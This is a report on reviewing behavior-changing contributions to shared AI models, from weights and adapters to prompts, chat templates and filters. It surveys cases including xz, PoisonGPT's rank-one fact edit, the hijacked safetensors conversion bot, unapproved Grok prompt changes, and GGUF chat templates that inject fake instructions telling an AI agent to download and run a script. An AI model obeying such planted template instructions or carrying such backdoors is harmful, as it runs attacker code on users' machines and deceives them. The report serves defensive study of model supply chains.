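# How maintainers of shared AI models should review changes that alter behavior

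## What a behavior-changing contribution is

A behavior-changing contribution is a proposed change to a shared AI model whose purpose or effect is to alter what the model does. A shared model is a publicly downloadable AI model, a fine-tuned version of one, or a safety filter that many people and products depend on. The change may consist of new numbers inside the model, new training data, a reworded instruction, or a new entry on a list of blocked words. A maintainer, a person or group with the right to accept changes into a project's official version, decides whether to accept it. Maintainers of ordinary software have made such decisions for decades, largely by reading the change. Reading a change to a model often doesn't reveal how the model will behave, because no part of the file states the behavior.

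Most shared models sit on a hub, a site that hosts models and their change histories. The best known is Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, according to a March report by Hugging Face (2026).

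Popular models are also used to build other models. The same report counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. By the end of November, the number of derivatives had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. These counts clearly use different definitions, but by any of them, more than 100,000 models are based on this one family.

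### The parts of a shared model

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its behavior. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in layer after layer, and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up about 16 gigabytes.

Training sets a model's weights. The training program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as medical questions or a new language. According to Raffel (2021), in *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, the usual method typically updates every weight at every step, so even a small amount of fine-tuning usually changes all of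 them.

An adapter avoids some of that bulk. It is a small file of extra weights that changes a larger model when loaded with it. In the most common design, a table of original weights W stays as it is, and the adapter supplies two thin tables, B and A, whose product the software adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. But their product is the same size as W and can change every number in it, so a small adapter file doesn't imply a small change in behavior.

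People can read the pieces that surround the weights. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. A chat template is a short program, shipped with a model, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, including markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A safety filter is a model or rule set that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. Many filters score each message and block it if the score is above a threshold; simpler ones look for words on a list.

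### How a change reaches users

A publisher puts the model's weights, settings, template and descriptive page (the "model card") in a repository. Hugging Face describes a repository as a version-controlled folder, which keeps the history of every file and can show the differences between versions. Someone outside the project can propose a change to a file by opening a pull request. The maintainers review it and, if they accept the change, merge it into the official version.

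Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains how pull requests work. The contributor's files go to a side branch in the same repository, and people who copy the repository do not receive that branch by default. Maintainers inspect the proposal in the "Files changed" tab and discuss it in a comment thread. A draft pull request cannot be merged until its author publishes it. Owners can also turn pull requests off.

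Once a change to a shared model is merged, it can reach users who never chose it. Common loading software fetches the current official version unless the user has named a specific one. Careful users name an exact version, which is called pinning, so that later changes do not arrive automatically. Users who have not pinned a version may get the new behavior the next time their program starts.

Pull requests that alter weights are still rare. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, gathered data on 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face up to December 2024 and found that only 8.5% had received any comments or pull requests. Outsiders mostly contributed documentation. One exception was Geneformer, a model of gene activity, whose pull requests included substantive technical work. Activity around a model lasted about six weeks on average. Choksi et al. see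 little incentive for anyone to keep updating old weights when the same computing time could go into a better model.

Far more often, changed behavior is published as a new repository. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to keep different weights in separate repositories, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. The maintainer of a project that uses the old model must then decide whether to switch to the new one. That maintainer faces the same difficulty as one reviewing a pull request, but usually has less chance to question the contributor.

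### The routes, and what a reviewer sees on each

| Route | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | File names, sizes and digital fingerprints; the contributor's description | Nearly everything about the behavior |
| Adapter | A small file of numbers; settings that name the base model and the layers affected | What the adapter does, alone and together with other adapters |
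| Training data | Readable examples, often too many to read | What a model will learn from them |
| System prompt | Every word, old and new | How the model responds to the new wording |
| Chat template | Every line of a short program | How the model responds to the text that the program produces |
| Filter threshold or word list | One number, or a few words | Which real messages now fall on the other side |
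| File conversion | A file in another format, different in nearly every byte | Whether anything changed besides the format |

Training data seems the easiest of these to review, since people can read examples, but it is often unavailable. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which defines "open source", asks for. A maintainer who receives weights from elsewhere will usually have to judge them without seeing the training examples.

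File conversion is sometimes purely clerical. Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* gives, as a sample use of pull requests, an outsider supplying a model's weights for TensorFlow, a programming library that the original publisher had not supported. If such a conversion only repackages the numbers, a script can confirm that none have changed. Compression is harder to check because it rounds each weight to a coarser value. This might shrink an 8-billion-weight model from 16 gigabytes to about 4, but it also changes almost every number, so a deliberate edit could go unnoticed. The reviewer's best check is to repeat the conversion from the original file, with the same tool and settings, and see whether the result matches.

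### Changes that can be read and changes that cannot

Suppose a safety filter scores each message from 0 to 1 and is documented as blocking any message that scores 0.8 or more, but its code tests `score > 0.8`. A contributor replaces `>` with `>=`. A reviewer can tell from that one character that the filter will now block messages that score exactly 0.8 and will otherwise behave as before. Code is not always so transparent. In 2024, a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used across Linux systems, got past review. But a reviewer can at least ask what each line of code is for.

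Suppose a contributor offers an update to an 8-billion-parameter chat model, with a note that it answers better in Portuguese. One weight has gone from 0.0132 to 0.0134, the next from −0.2071 to −0.2070, and so on through billions more. Software can list every difference exactly, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the list whether the model's Portuguese had improved, or whether it had also become less reliable about drug doses. The effect of each weight depends on the others, and any one skill is spread across a great many weights.

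Choksi and colleagues observe that contributors can attribute a line of code to someone and argue about it, whereas weights are hard to read and conceal the individual choices that went into them. It is hard to argue usefully about a small change to a weight when nobody knows what the weight does.

Making an update smaller does little to make it easier to review. Raffel describes a method from his own group that trained as few as 0.5% of a model's parameters, with results similar to training them all. This saves a lot of storage and bandwidth, but in an 8-billion-parameter model it would still change 40 million numbers, and a reviewer could not tell what any of them means.

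Prompts and templates lie in between. A reviewer can read the sentence "Keep answers under fifty words" in a system prompt and see why somebody wants it, but has to run the model to learn whether it will meet the limit by cutting pleasantries or by cutting safety warnings. A chat template is a program that turns a conversation into text, so a reviewer can trace exactly what text comes out, but not how the weights then turn that text into an answer. If a template omits the marker at the end of a user's turn, a reviewer can see the mistake but can't predict its effect. The model may ramble, or continue the user's message as if it were its own.

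The threshold in the filter example belongs in the same category as the prompts. Changing `0.8` to `0.7` is as easy to read as changing `>` to `>=` on the same line, but its effect depends on which messages the model scores between the two values. Those might be threats or questions from nurses about overdoses, and a reviewer needs a sample of real messages to find out.

### Accidents, backdoors and disputed changes

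An unwanted change may be an accident. This is called a behavioral regression, a case or class of cases that an earlier version handled acceptably and a new version does not. The Portuguese update that spoils answers about drug doses would be one. Since nobody is hiding the regression, a test on drug doses would expose it, but it is hard to think of that test when reviewing a language update.

A backdoor is behavior planted in a model or program that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or other condition, activates it. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless the user mentions a certain company, and then write programs with a security hole. Passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because an attacker would have built it to pass them. If a reviewer finds insecure code from the new version, they may be unable to tell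 from the weights alone whether the cause was sabotage or carelessly chosen training examples.

People object to some changes that are neither mistaken nor hidden. An update that makes a model refuse fewer questions about drugs may suit a hospital but alarm a school. An extreme case is GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on posts from a notorious message board. As Choksi and colleagues recount, it reproduced the board's hateful language and then posted thousands of messages there. More testing would not settle an argument over such a model, since both sides already agree on what it does. When open-source developers cannot resolve a disagreement, the dissenters have long been able to fork the project, which means copying it and developing the copy on their own. Raffel recommends forking for models too. Copying weights is easy, but the official version keeps the name and the users who never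 heard about the dispute, so what goes into it still matters.

All three concern what the model does when it runs. Malicious code in a model file is a separate danger. Some older files use Python's "pickle" format, which can carry instructions that the computer executes when someone loads the file. An attacker can use these to steal passwords before the model runs, even if the model itself is sound. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, and a newer format, safetensors, prevents this attack by storing only numbers and labels. Neither measure protects against harmful changes in behavior, because a backdoored model can be stored in a safetensors file with no instructions for a scanner to find. Chat templates raise both concerns because they are programs that also shape what the model reads. Loading software normally runs them in a sandbox that isolates them from the rest of the computer, but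 a template can still change the model's input from inside the sandbox.

People who have worked on the problem disagree about how maintainers should decide what to accept. Some would run automated tests on every proposed change and merge what passes, as software projects do. Others would require provenance, a checkable record of who made a file, from what, and by which steps. A third group would use model diffing, which compares the outputs or internal activity of two versions of a model to find what changed. The most demanding proposal is for contributors to submit data and training recipes instead of finished weights, so that maintainers can review the data and recipes and produce the model themselves.

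## How harmful changes were accepted: xz and the AI cases

The best-documented case of a harmful change being accepted comes from ordinary software. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the right to publish new versions of xz, the compression tool, and used that access to plant a backdoor. The AI cases are mostly smaller, and two were demonstrations by security researchers, but several involved similar failures.

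### The xz backdoor

Lasse Collin and others designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and Collin went on maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby. Linux distributions, the organizations that assemble and ship versions of Linux, came to use it widely. One part of xz, the library liblzma, also ended up inside sshd, the program that handles remote logins on many servers. This happened because Debian and several other distributions, rather than sshd's own developers, had modified sshd to work with another component that loaded liblzma. Anyone who controlled xz could therefore run code in the login process of many machines.

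*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how Jia Tan got into that position. Jia Tan's first contribution, in October 2021, was a harmless settings file for text editors. More harmless patches followed, and Collin first merged one in February 2022. In April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be merged, although Collin had already accepted four. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz.

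Collin apologized for the delays and wrote that Jia Tan, who had been helping privately, might take on a bigger role, since "my resources are too limited". The complaints got worse, and Kumar wrote that nothing would move until the project had a new maintainer. When Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems, Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing xz to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks it likely that someone invented these people to pressure Collin.

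The handover took about nine months. Jia Tan was merging changes directly by the end of December 2022, and built and published a release for the first time in March 2023. That month Jia Tan also changed the settings of Google's automated bug-finding service to receive its reports about xz. In June, a contributor named Hans Jansen offered a plausible speed improvement, which Collin reworked and accepted, and which the backdoor later depended on. In July, Jia Tan switched the new feature off during Google's automated tests, giving a technical reason. Cox notes that either change could have been innocent by itself, which is roughly why they passed ordinary code review.

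The first of the backdoor's two parts was a set of binary test files that Jia Tan added to the public repository on February 23, 2024. Developers need odd and damaged files to test a compression tool. According to documentation that had been in the project for years, people had made many of these files by hand, so no better "source code" for them existed. Reviewers could see the new files but couldn't read their contents. After the backdoor was discovered, Freund (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that no test in the new version, 5.6.0, used them.

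The other part was a build script that extracted the hidden code and put it into liblzma. Jia Tan kept the malicious version of this script out of the repository and placed it only in the release archive, the bundle from which distributions build their packages. Such archives normally contain some files that the repository lacks, so an extra one wasn't suspicious. The Linux vendor Red Hat (2024) confirmed that only the download package contained the complete attack, so someone who read every change in the repository would not have seen the whole backdoor. Collin (Larhzu, 2024) said that Jia Tan had created and signed both malicious archives, so checking the signature would not have helped either.

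Version 5.6.0 soon caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan published a false fix on March 8 and replaced the test files the next day, saying the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed within hours. Meanwhile, Jia Tan urged Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new releases. Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to do the same, and more accounts with no other history supported the request.

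Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. According to the security company Duo, he was measuring the performance of the Postgres database when he noticed that logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A refused login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the delay to xz itself and published the finding on March 29. The delay came from the backdoor searching through tables in memory. The backdoor stayed inactive in some debugging setups, apparently to make it harder to analyze.

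The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told users to go back to an earlier version, such as 5.4.6 (*Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094*, 2024). The damage seems to have been small. Freund wrote that few distributions had adopted the two versions yet, most of them only in pre-release editions. Collin published clean releases on May 29. But xz may not have been the only target. On April 15, OpenJS and OpenSSF, two foundations that support open-source projects, warned of another takeover attempt, which had failed (notice on Openwall, 2024).

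It would be unfair to blame only one tired volunteer, because the distributions also took the release archive without comparing it with the repository. By then the attacker was legitimately authorized to release the software, as Feross Aboukhadijeh, who heads the security company Socket, noted in a comment that Duo published.

Two details of the xz case don't apply well to AI models. The unreadable files in xz were exceptions in a project made mostly of readable code, but the main content of a model's repository is an unreadable file. Freund also found the xz backdoor by investigating a delay. Changing a language model's weights doesn't change the number of multiplications it does, so a backdoor that consists only of changed weights would not slow it down.

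### Two demonstrations on Hugging Face

In 2023, the company Mithril Security showed how little of a model an attacker would have to change. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how the company edited a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions much as before.

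They used a published technique, Rank-One Model Editing. "Rank-one" means the change to a table of weights is the product of one column of numbers and one row, as in the adapter formula W + BA with an inner width of 1. The editor specifies a subject and a new answer, and the method computes a change that links them while disturbing other facts as little as possible.

Huynh and Hardouin then ran both versions of the model through ToxiGen, a standard test for hateful language, and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%. They argued that a hub that tested models before accepting them would have let the edited one in, since it would have accepted the original. This result is weaker than it seems, because a test for hateful language would not be expected to detect a false claim about the moon landing. A quiz on famous historical events might have caught it, but the maintainer would have to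 guess which fact the attacker had chosen to change.

Mithril uploaded the model under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. This was a new repository, so no maintainer had to approve the upload, and the only remaining check was that a user might notice the missing letter. Huynh and Hardouin concede that this part of the attack is easy to defend against. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account.

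Few people seem to have been deceived. People downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that most of those who downloaded the model probably already knew about the edit. Hugging Face's spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, pointed out that Mithril was about to sell a product for proving where models come from, but she agreed that existing methods of examining models can miss important behavior.

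The second demonstration involved maintainers who were actually accepting changes. Hugging Face wanted publishers to move from the pickle format to the safer safetensors, so it ran a service that converted a model's weights and offered the new file to the owner as a pull request from an official bot. Anyone, not just the owner, could request a conversion of a public model.

*Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024 by the security company HiddenLayer, described a way to take over the service. The converter ran any code inside the pickle files it opened, in the same environment that held the bot's credentials. An attacker could have used this to send pull requests in the bot's name to any repository, or to alter other people's models while the service converted them. HiddenLayer did most of its testing on its own copy of the service. It also confirmed that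 a crafted file could get through the live one, but stopped without taking the credentials. It notified Hugging Face before publishing.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had each accepted some of them. The maintainers of one Google image model, which had more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, had only ever accepted one pull request, and it came from the bot. They had rejected another that proposed a change to the model's descriptive page. They could read the change they rejected but not the bot's, which they presumably accepted because they trusted the sender. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but could not say whether someone had already used the weakness elsewhere.

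This failure was avoidable, since a script can confirm that a change of format has not changed any numbers. The service's safeguard compared the sizes of the old and new files and stopped if they differed by more than 1%. That would catch a missing piece but not altered weights, which take up exactly as much space as the originals.

### Unapproved changes to Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on xAI's own servers, so it is not a shared model in the sense used here. But its system prompt has the same problem on a large scale, because changing a few words in it alters what every user gets.

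In February 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok's publicly visible prompt had a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reverted it as soon as people complained. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working, since the open prompt had let the public spot the problem. But the public spotted it only after the change went live, and nobody at the company had needed to approve it first.

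In the early hours of May 14, 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X, and the change got past an existing review process. For several hours that Wednesday, people who asked Grok about other things received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that the questions covered topics such as sports and software, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes one about a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, first documented the pattern. xAI restored the earlier prompt.

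In its statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, xAI admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". It promised to add further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It did not say who had made this change or how that person had avoided review.

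Publishing the prompts turned out to be a weak safeguard. In July, Grok began posting antisemitic replies, and xAI traced them to three instructions in the prompt, including a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, a software developer, found that this sentence had never appeared in the published prompts (*14 posts tagged "grok"*, on Willison's blog). xAI was updating the public repository by hand, so it didn't necessarily match the prompt in use. The cause may have been carelessness, but Jia Tan exploited the same gap in xz between the public version that outsiders could inspect and the version that shipped.

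xAI had the right text but still had to run experiments to find out which lines were responsible. The prompt is also not the only influence on a model's behavior. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt update could be the whole explanation, because similar edits do not push other companies' models into racism. The Decoder reports that in April Grok had stopped repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump although, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed. This suggests that the company was also steering the model by other means. A reviewer who sees only the prompt can miss changes made elsewhere.

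### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers can install as a code editor extension. In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to its public source code repository, and the next release, 1.84.0, delivered that code to users.

*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, attributes this to an access token, a credential that lets one program act on another. The token was in the settings of the system that builds the extension and had more permissions than it should have. It let the attacker commit code directly, and the release process included that code automatically. After discovering this in an investigation, AWS revoked the token, removed the code and published version 1.85.0. It withdrew the bad version and also asked users to update any copies derived from it.

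No check before release caught the malicious code, but it contained a syntax error and never ran. AWS says that this kept it from changing any service or any customer's systems. Comparing the release with the repository would have exposed the xz attack but not this one, because here the repository contained the malicious code too. A rule that a second person must approve each change might have stopped it, provided that the token couldn't override the rule.

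### A copied filter and a change made after upload

*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that HiddenLayer found on May 7, 2026. Its model card was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including a link to the genuine documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a small program that came with the model. On Windows, that program downloaded software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

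The attacker had expected some users to read the program's code. It began with dummy code that imitated loading a model, and the function that did the downloading had a name that suggested a file-integrity check. The program also fetched instructions from an outside website, so the attacker could change what it did without touching the repository. Even a careful review of the file could not have established what it would do later.

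The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The real number of victims is unknown, but popularity on a hub can clearly be bought or faked, so it is not a safe substitute for review. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also linked it to six repositories that another account had uploaded on April 24 and that contained nearly the same program.

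This was ordinary malware, and the model's behavior had little to do with it. In November 2026, attackers combined malware with the model's behavior. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, made on November 26 for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. All five were in GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and chat template into one file for people who run models on their own computers.

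On November 22, a new account called Mir2k created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other two held "uncensored" models, which had their refusals removed. Each model file ended with a hidden program for remotely controlling a Windows computer. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts that the file's header points to, so it ignored the hidden program and the models worked normally.

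The chat templates were also clean at first. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the uploads to November 22 and 24 and the template change to November 26. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. Loading the model alone did not trigger the attack. People who had downloaded the files before the change had the program on their computers, but not the templates that produced the command to run it.

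In the three timdedid models, when the user's message contained a common two-word phrase, the chat template added a fake instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This would work only if the model followed it and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Researchers had already demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in the laboratory, but Düzgün knew of no earlier report of an attacker adding one days after upload to activate a program inside the same file.

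The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. Düzgün calls these victims in the article's title but says in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of computers the attackers infected is unknown. All five repositories were still online on November 27, but Hugging Face had disabled them by November 29, according to Cornelißen. Disabling a repository does not remove the copies that people already have. On November 29, Cornelißen also found one timdedid file still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models. Its digital fingerprint matched the malicious file's, and the page showed 173 downloads.

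ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus software did not flag the live files. Cornelißen adds that Hugging Face scans only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, and many language models are larger. The template was readable text, but someone looking at the repository's history would have seen only that a very large file had changed, and would have had to open its metadata to find the new instruction. According to ThreatRoundup, Malspark examined 572,184 templates. A program can do this because the instructions in a template are readable, but no equivalent search could have found PoisonGPT's edit among the weights of 3 million models.

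Cornelißen advises users to record the exact version they have checked, distribute that file within their organization, and examine each new version before adopting it. This would have protected anyone who had pinned an earlier version from Mir2k's later instruction, but not from the program already hidden in that earlier version. A matching fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone checked it, so anything the check missed is still there.

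### Who made the changes

None of the real attacks on AI products described here altered a model's weights. The attackers changed prompts, templates and program code, all of which people can read. Only the two demonstrations concerned weights. Perhaps attackers have found the readable parts easier to exploit, or perhaps someone has altered a popular model's weights and nobody has noticed. These incidents can't settle which, because people discovered each one through something visible, such as strange replies, suspicious code or a slow login.

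The table lists the two demonstrations last. Both changes to Grok's prompt were real incidents. xAI described them as unauthorized, and it is unclear whether anyone meant harm.

| Who made the change | Case | Status | Reach | How it came to light | Review step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Mir2k and timdedid chat templates, November 2026 | Real attack | 2,428 downloads; infections unknown | Malspark scanned every public model repository | Nobody checked the templates, including those that Mir2k replaced after upload |
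| Impersonator | Fake privacy filter, May 2026 | Real attack | About 244,000 downloads, almost certainly inflated | HiddenLayer found the malicious program | Users relied on a copied model card and a high ranking |
| Trusted insider, at first a stranger | xz, 2021 to 2024 | Real attack | Mostly pre-release Linux distributions | Freund investigated slow logins | Distributions did not compare the release archive with the repository |
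| Trusted insider | Grok's prompt, February 2025 | Real, unapproved change | Grok's users | Users read the prompt | The employee needed nobody's approval |
| Probably a trusted insider | Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Real, unapproved change | Users of Grok on X, for several hours | Users saw irrelevant replies | Someone bypassed the review process |
| Attacker with a hijacked tool | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Real attack | Installations of version 1.84.0; the code did not run | AWS investigated | The release process included new code automatically |
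| Impersonator | PoisonGPT, 2023 | Demonstration | Just over 40 downloads | Its makers announced it | Users had only the account name to go by; a standard test did not cover the edited fact |
| Researchers with a hijacked tool | Safetensors conversion bot, February 2024 | Demonstration | No known victims; the bot had made 42,657 contributions | HiddenLayer published its test | Maintainers accepted weights because they trusted the bot |

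## First view: build models as open-source software is built

In December 2021, the computer scientist Colin Raffel proposed that communities improve shared models the way programmers improve shared programs: through small changes, automatic tests, merges and version numbers. He objected that most popular models stayed exactly as released until a better one replaced them, even though people had downloaded one such model, the language model BERT, tens of millions of times. He contrasted this with the programming language Python, which would lack sets, Unicode support and thousands of bug fixes, most of which came from its community, if it had never been updated after its first release.

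Raffel also argues from cost, citing an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would cost about $4.6 million. At that price, a few rich companies make the popular models and most researchers have no part in designing them. In 2023 he published a shorter version of his argument, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, in Communications of the ACM. There he cites BLOOM, an earlier community-built language model, as a sign that people want to work this way but lack mature tools.

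### Tests and version numbers

Under the proposal, a contributor trains the current model further and submits the difference, and the maintainers run automatic tests on the result. For a model that other people will adapt, the natural test is to fine-tune it on a task and measure how well it does. This is slow because fine-tuning for one task typically takes hundreds or thousands of training steps, a thorough suite has dozens of tasks, and the maintainers would have to repeat the suite for every proposed change. Raffel suggests reusing the fine-tuning updates from the previous version, or building models that handle many tasks without fine-tuning. Today's chat models can do the latter, so testing time is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2021.

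Deciding what the tests should require is harder. A test can check whether a sorting program sorts, but Christian Kästner, whom Raffel quotes in the 2023 article, says the question for a model is whether it is "acceptable", not whether it is "correct". For example, how many wrong answers about drug doses a maintainer can tolerate depends on who uses the model. Raffel wants maintainers to specify a model's intended uses and limitations, so that contributors know which changes are welcome.

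Users could see from the version number how much a model had changed. In semantic versioning, a common convention for software, a version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The last goes up for bug fixes, the middle one for new features that leave existing uses working, and the first for changes that may break existing uses. For a model, Raffel would raise the last number when only weights change and performance on the supported tasks doesn't drop significantly, the middle number when the model's structure changes but it keeps most of its weights, and the first when the project replaces the whole model with another for the same uses.

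All this depends on backward compatibility, the promise that what worked before an update still works after it. Raffel takes this to mean that an updated model keeps its performance on the tasks it targets and has the same kinds of input and output. This is a looser promise than in software, because performance is an average. If the old and new versions each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, the new one may have corrected 40 answers and broken 40 others. The update would still qualify as a patch, even though it would cause problems for anyone who relied on the 40 answers that are now wrong.

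Few publishers follow any such scheme. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices. In 40.87% of cases, publishers changed a weight file without recording the change in either the version name or the documentation. Where publishers distinguished major from minor versions, major versions averaged 31 changes and minor versions 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. Users can therefore learn little from a "v2" in a model's name about whether it is safe to switch.

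### An imagined project

Raffel ends the essay with a fictional project called CLAMP. Researchers at Salban University train a modest language model, set up a suite of tests and release version 1.0.0. Two other institutions train it further in parallel, and the maintainers merge both updates into version 1.0.1. A group called NetWatch then finds that language models can perform poorly on English written by non-native speakers, and the maintainers add its test to their suite. Another institute later proposes a way to shrink the model, but the maintainers reject the smaller version because it does worse on the new test.

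Later, students contribute a technique for adding languages, which becomes version 1.1.0. The maintainers reject a module for programming code as outside the project's scope, so its developers fork CLAMP. After a few years, a donation pays for a completely new model, version 2.0.0.

The rejected compression is the most persuasive part of the story, since the older tests might well have let it through. But the new test existed only because somebody had already noticed that weakness in language models. Every contributor in the story is also an openly identified group with good intentions, and a malicious contributor like Jia Tan would have passed for one of them for more than two years.

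### Git-Theta

*Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, 2023) supplied some of the missing tools by extending Git, the program most software developers use to track changes. Git's usual add-on for large files, Git LFS, treats a model as a single unit. If one weight changes, it stores the whole file again, and if two people have changed the file, it can detect only that the copies differ.

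Git-Theta divides the model into parameter groups, such as one table of weights in one layer. If a group hasn't changed, it stores a pointer to the earlier copy. If only a few weights in a group have changed, it can store just their positions and new values. For an adapter, it can store just the two thin tables. When someone compares two versions, Git-Theta lists the groups that differ. A reviewer of the Portuguese update could learn from this list that the contributor had changed, say, only the middle layers, but not how the change affected answers about drug doses.

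Git-Theta checks whether a group has changed by comparing fingerprints that ignore tiny rounding differences between computers. Two tables less than 0.00000001 apart get the same fingerprint at least 99% of the time. Kandpal and colleagues warn that this checks only the numbers, so a difference too small to count as a change could still alter the model's predictions. Ruling that out might require running the model on every possible input.

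They tested the tool on T0 3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, in six steps. They recorded the original model and trained an adapter for it on CB, a small set of reasoning questions about pairs of sentences. They then fine-tuned one branch on a similar set, RTE, and another on a third set, ANLI. Finally, they averaged the two branches and removed some vocabulary entries that the model no longer needed.

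| Step | Stored by Git LFS | Stored by Git-Theta | Time to record, Git LFS | Time to record, Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB | 2 min 25 s | 14 min 24 s |
| Adapter trained on CB | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB | 2 min 22 s | 7 min 47 s |
| Fine-tuning on RTE | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB | 2 min 24 s | 13 min 21 s |
| Fine-tuning on ANLI | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB | 2 min 23 s | 10 min 35 s |
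| Average of the two branches | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB | 2 min 23 s | 15 min 51 s |
| Removal of vocabulary entries | 11.4 GB | Almost nothing | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 41 s |

Kandpal and colleagues report totals of 57.0 GB for Git LFS and 41.5 GB for Git-Theta, but six copies of 11.4 GB come to 68.4 GB, so the saving may be larger than they state. Most of the saving comes from the adapter and the vocabulary step. When fine-tuning changes every weight, Git-Theta saves space only through compression and is several times slower than Git LFS. The merged model, an average of the branches, did better on RTE than the branch trained on RTE alone.

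### Why a clean merge proves little

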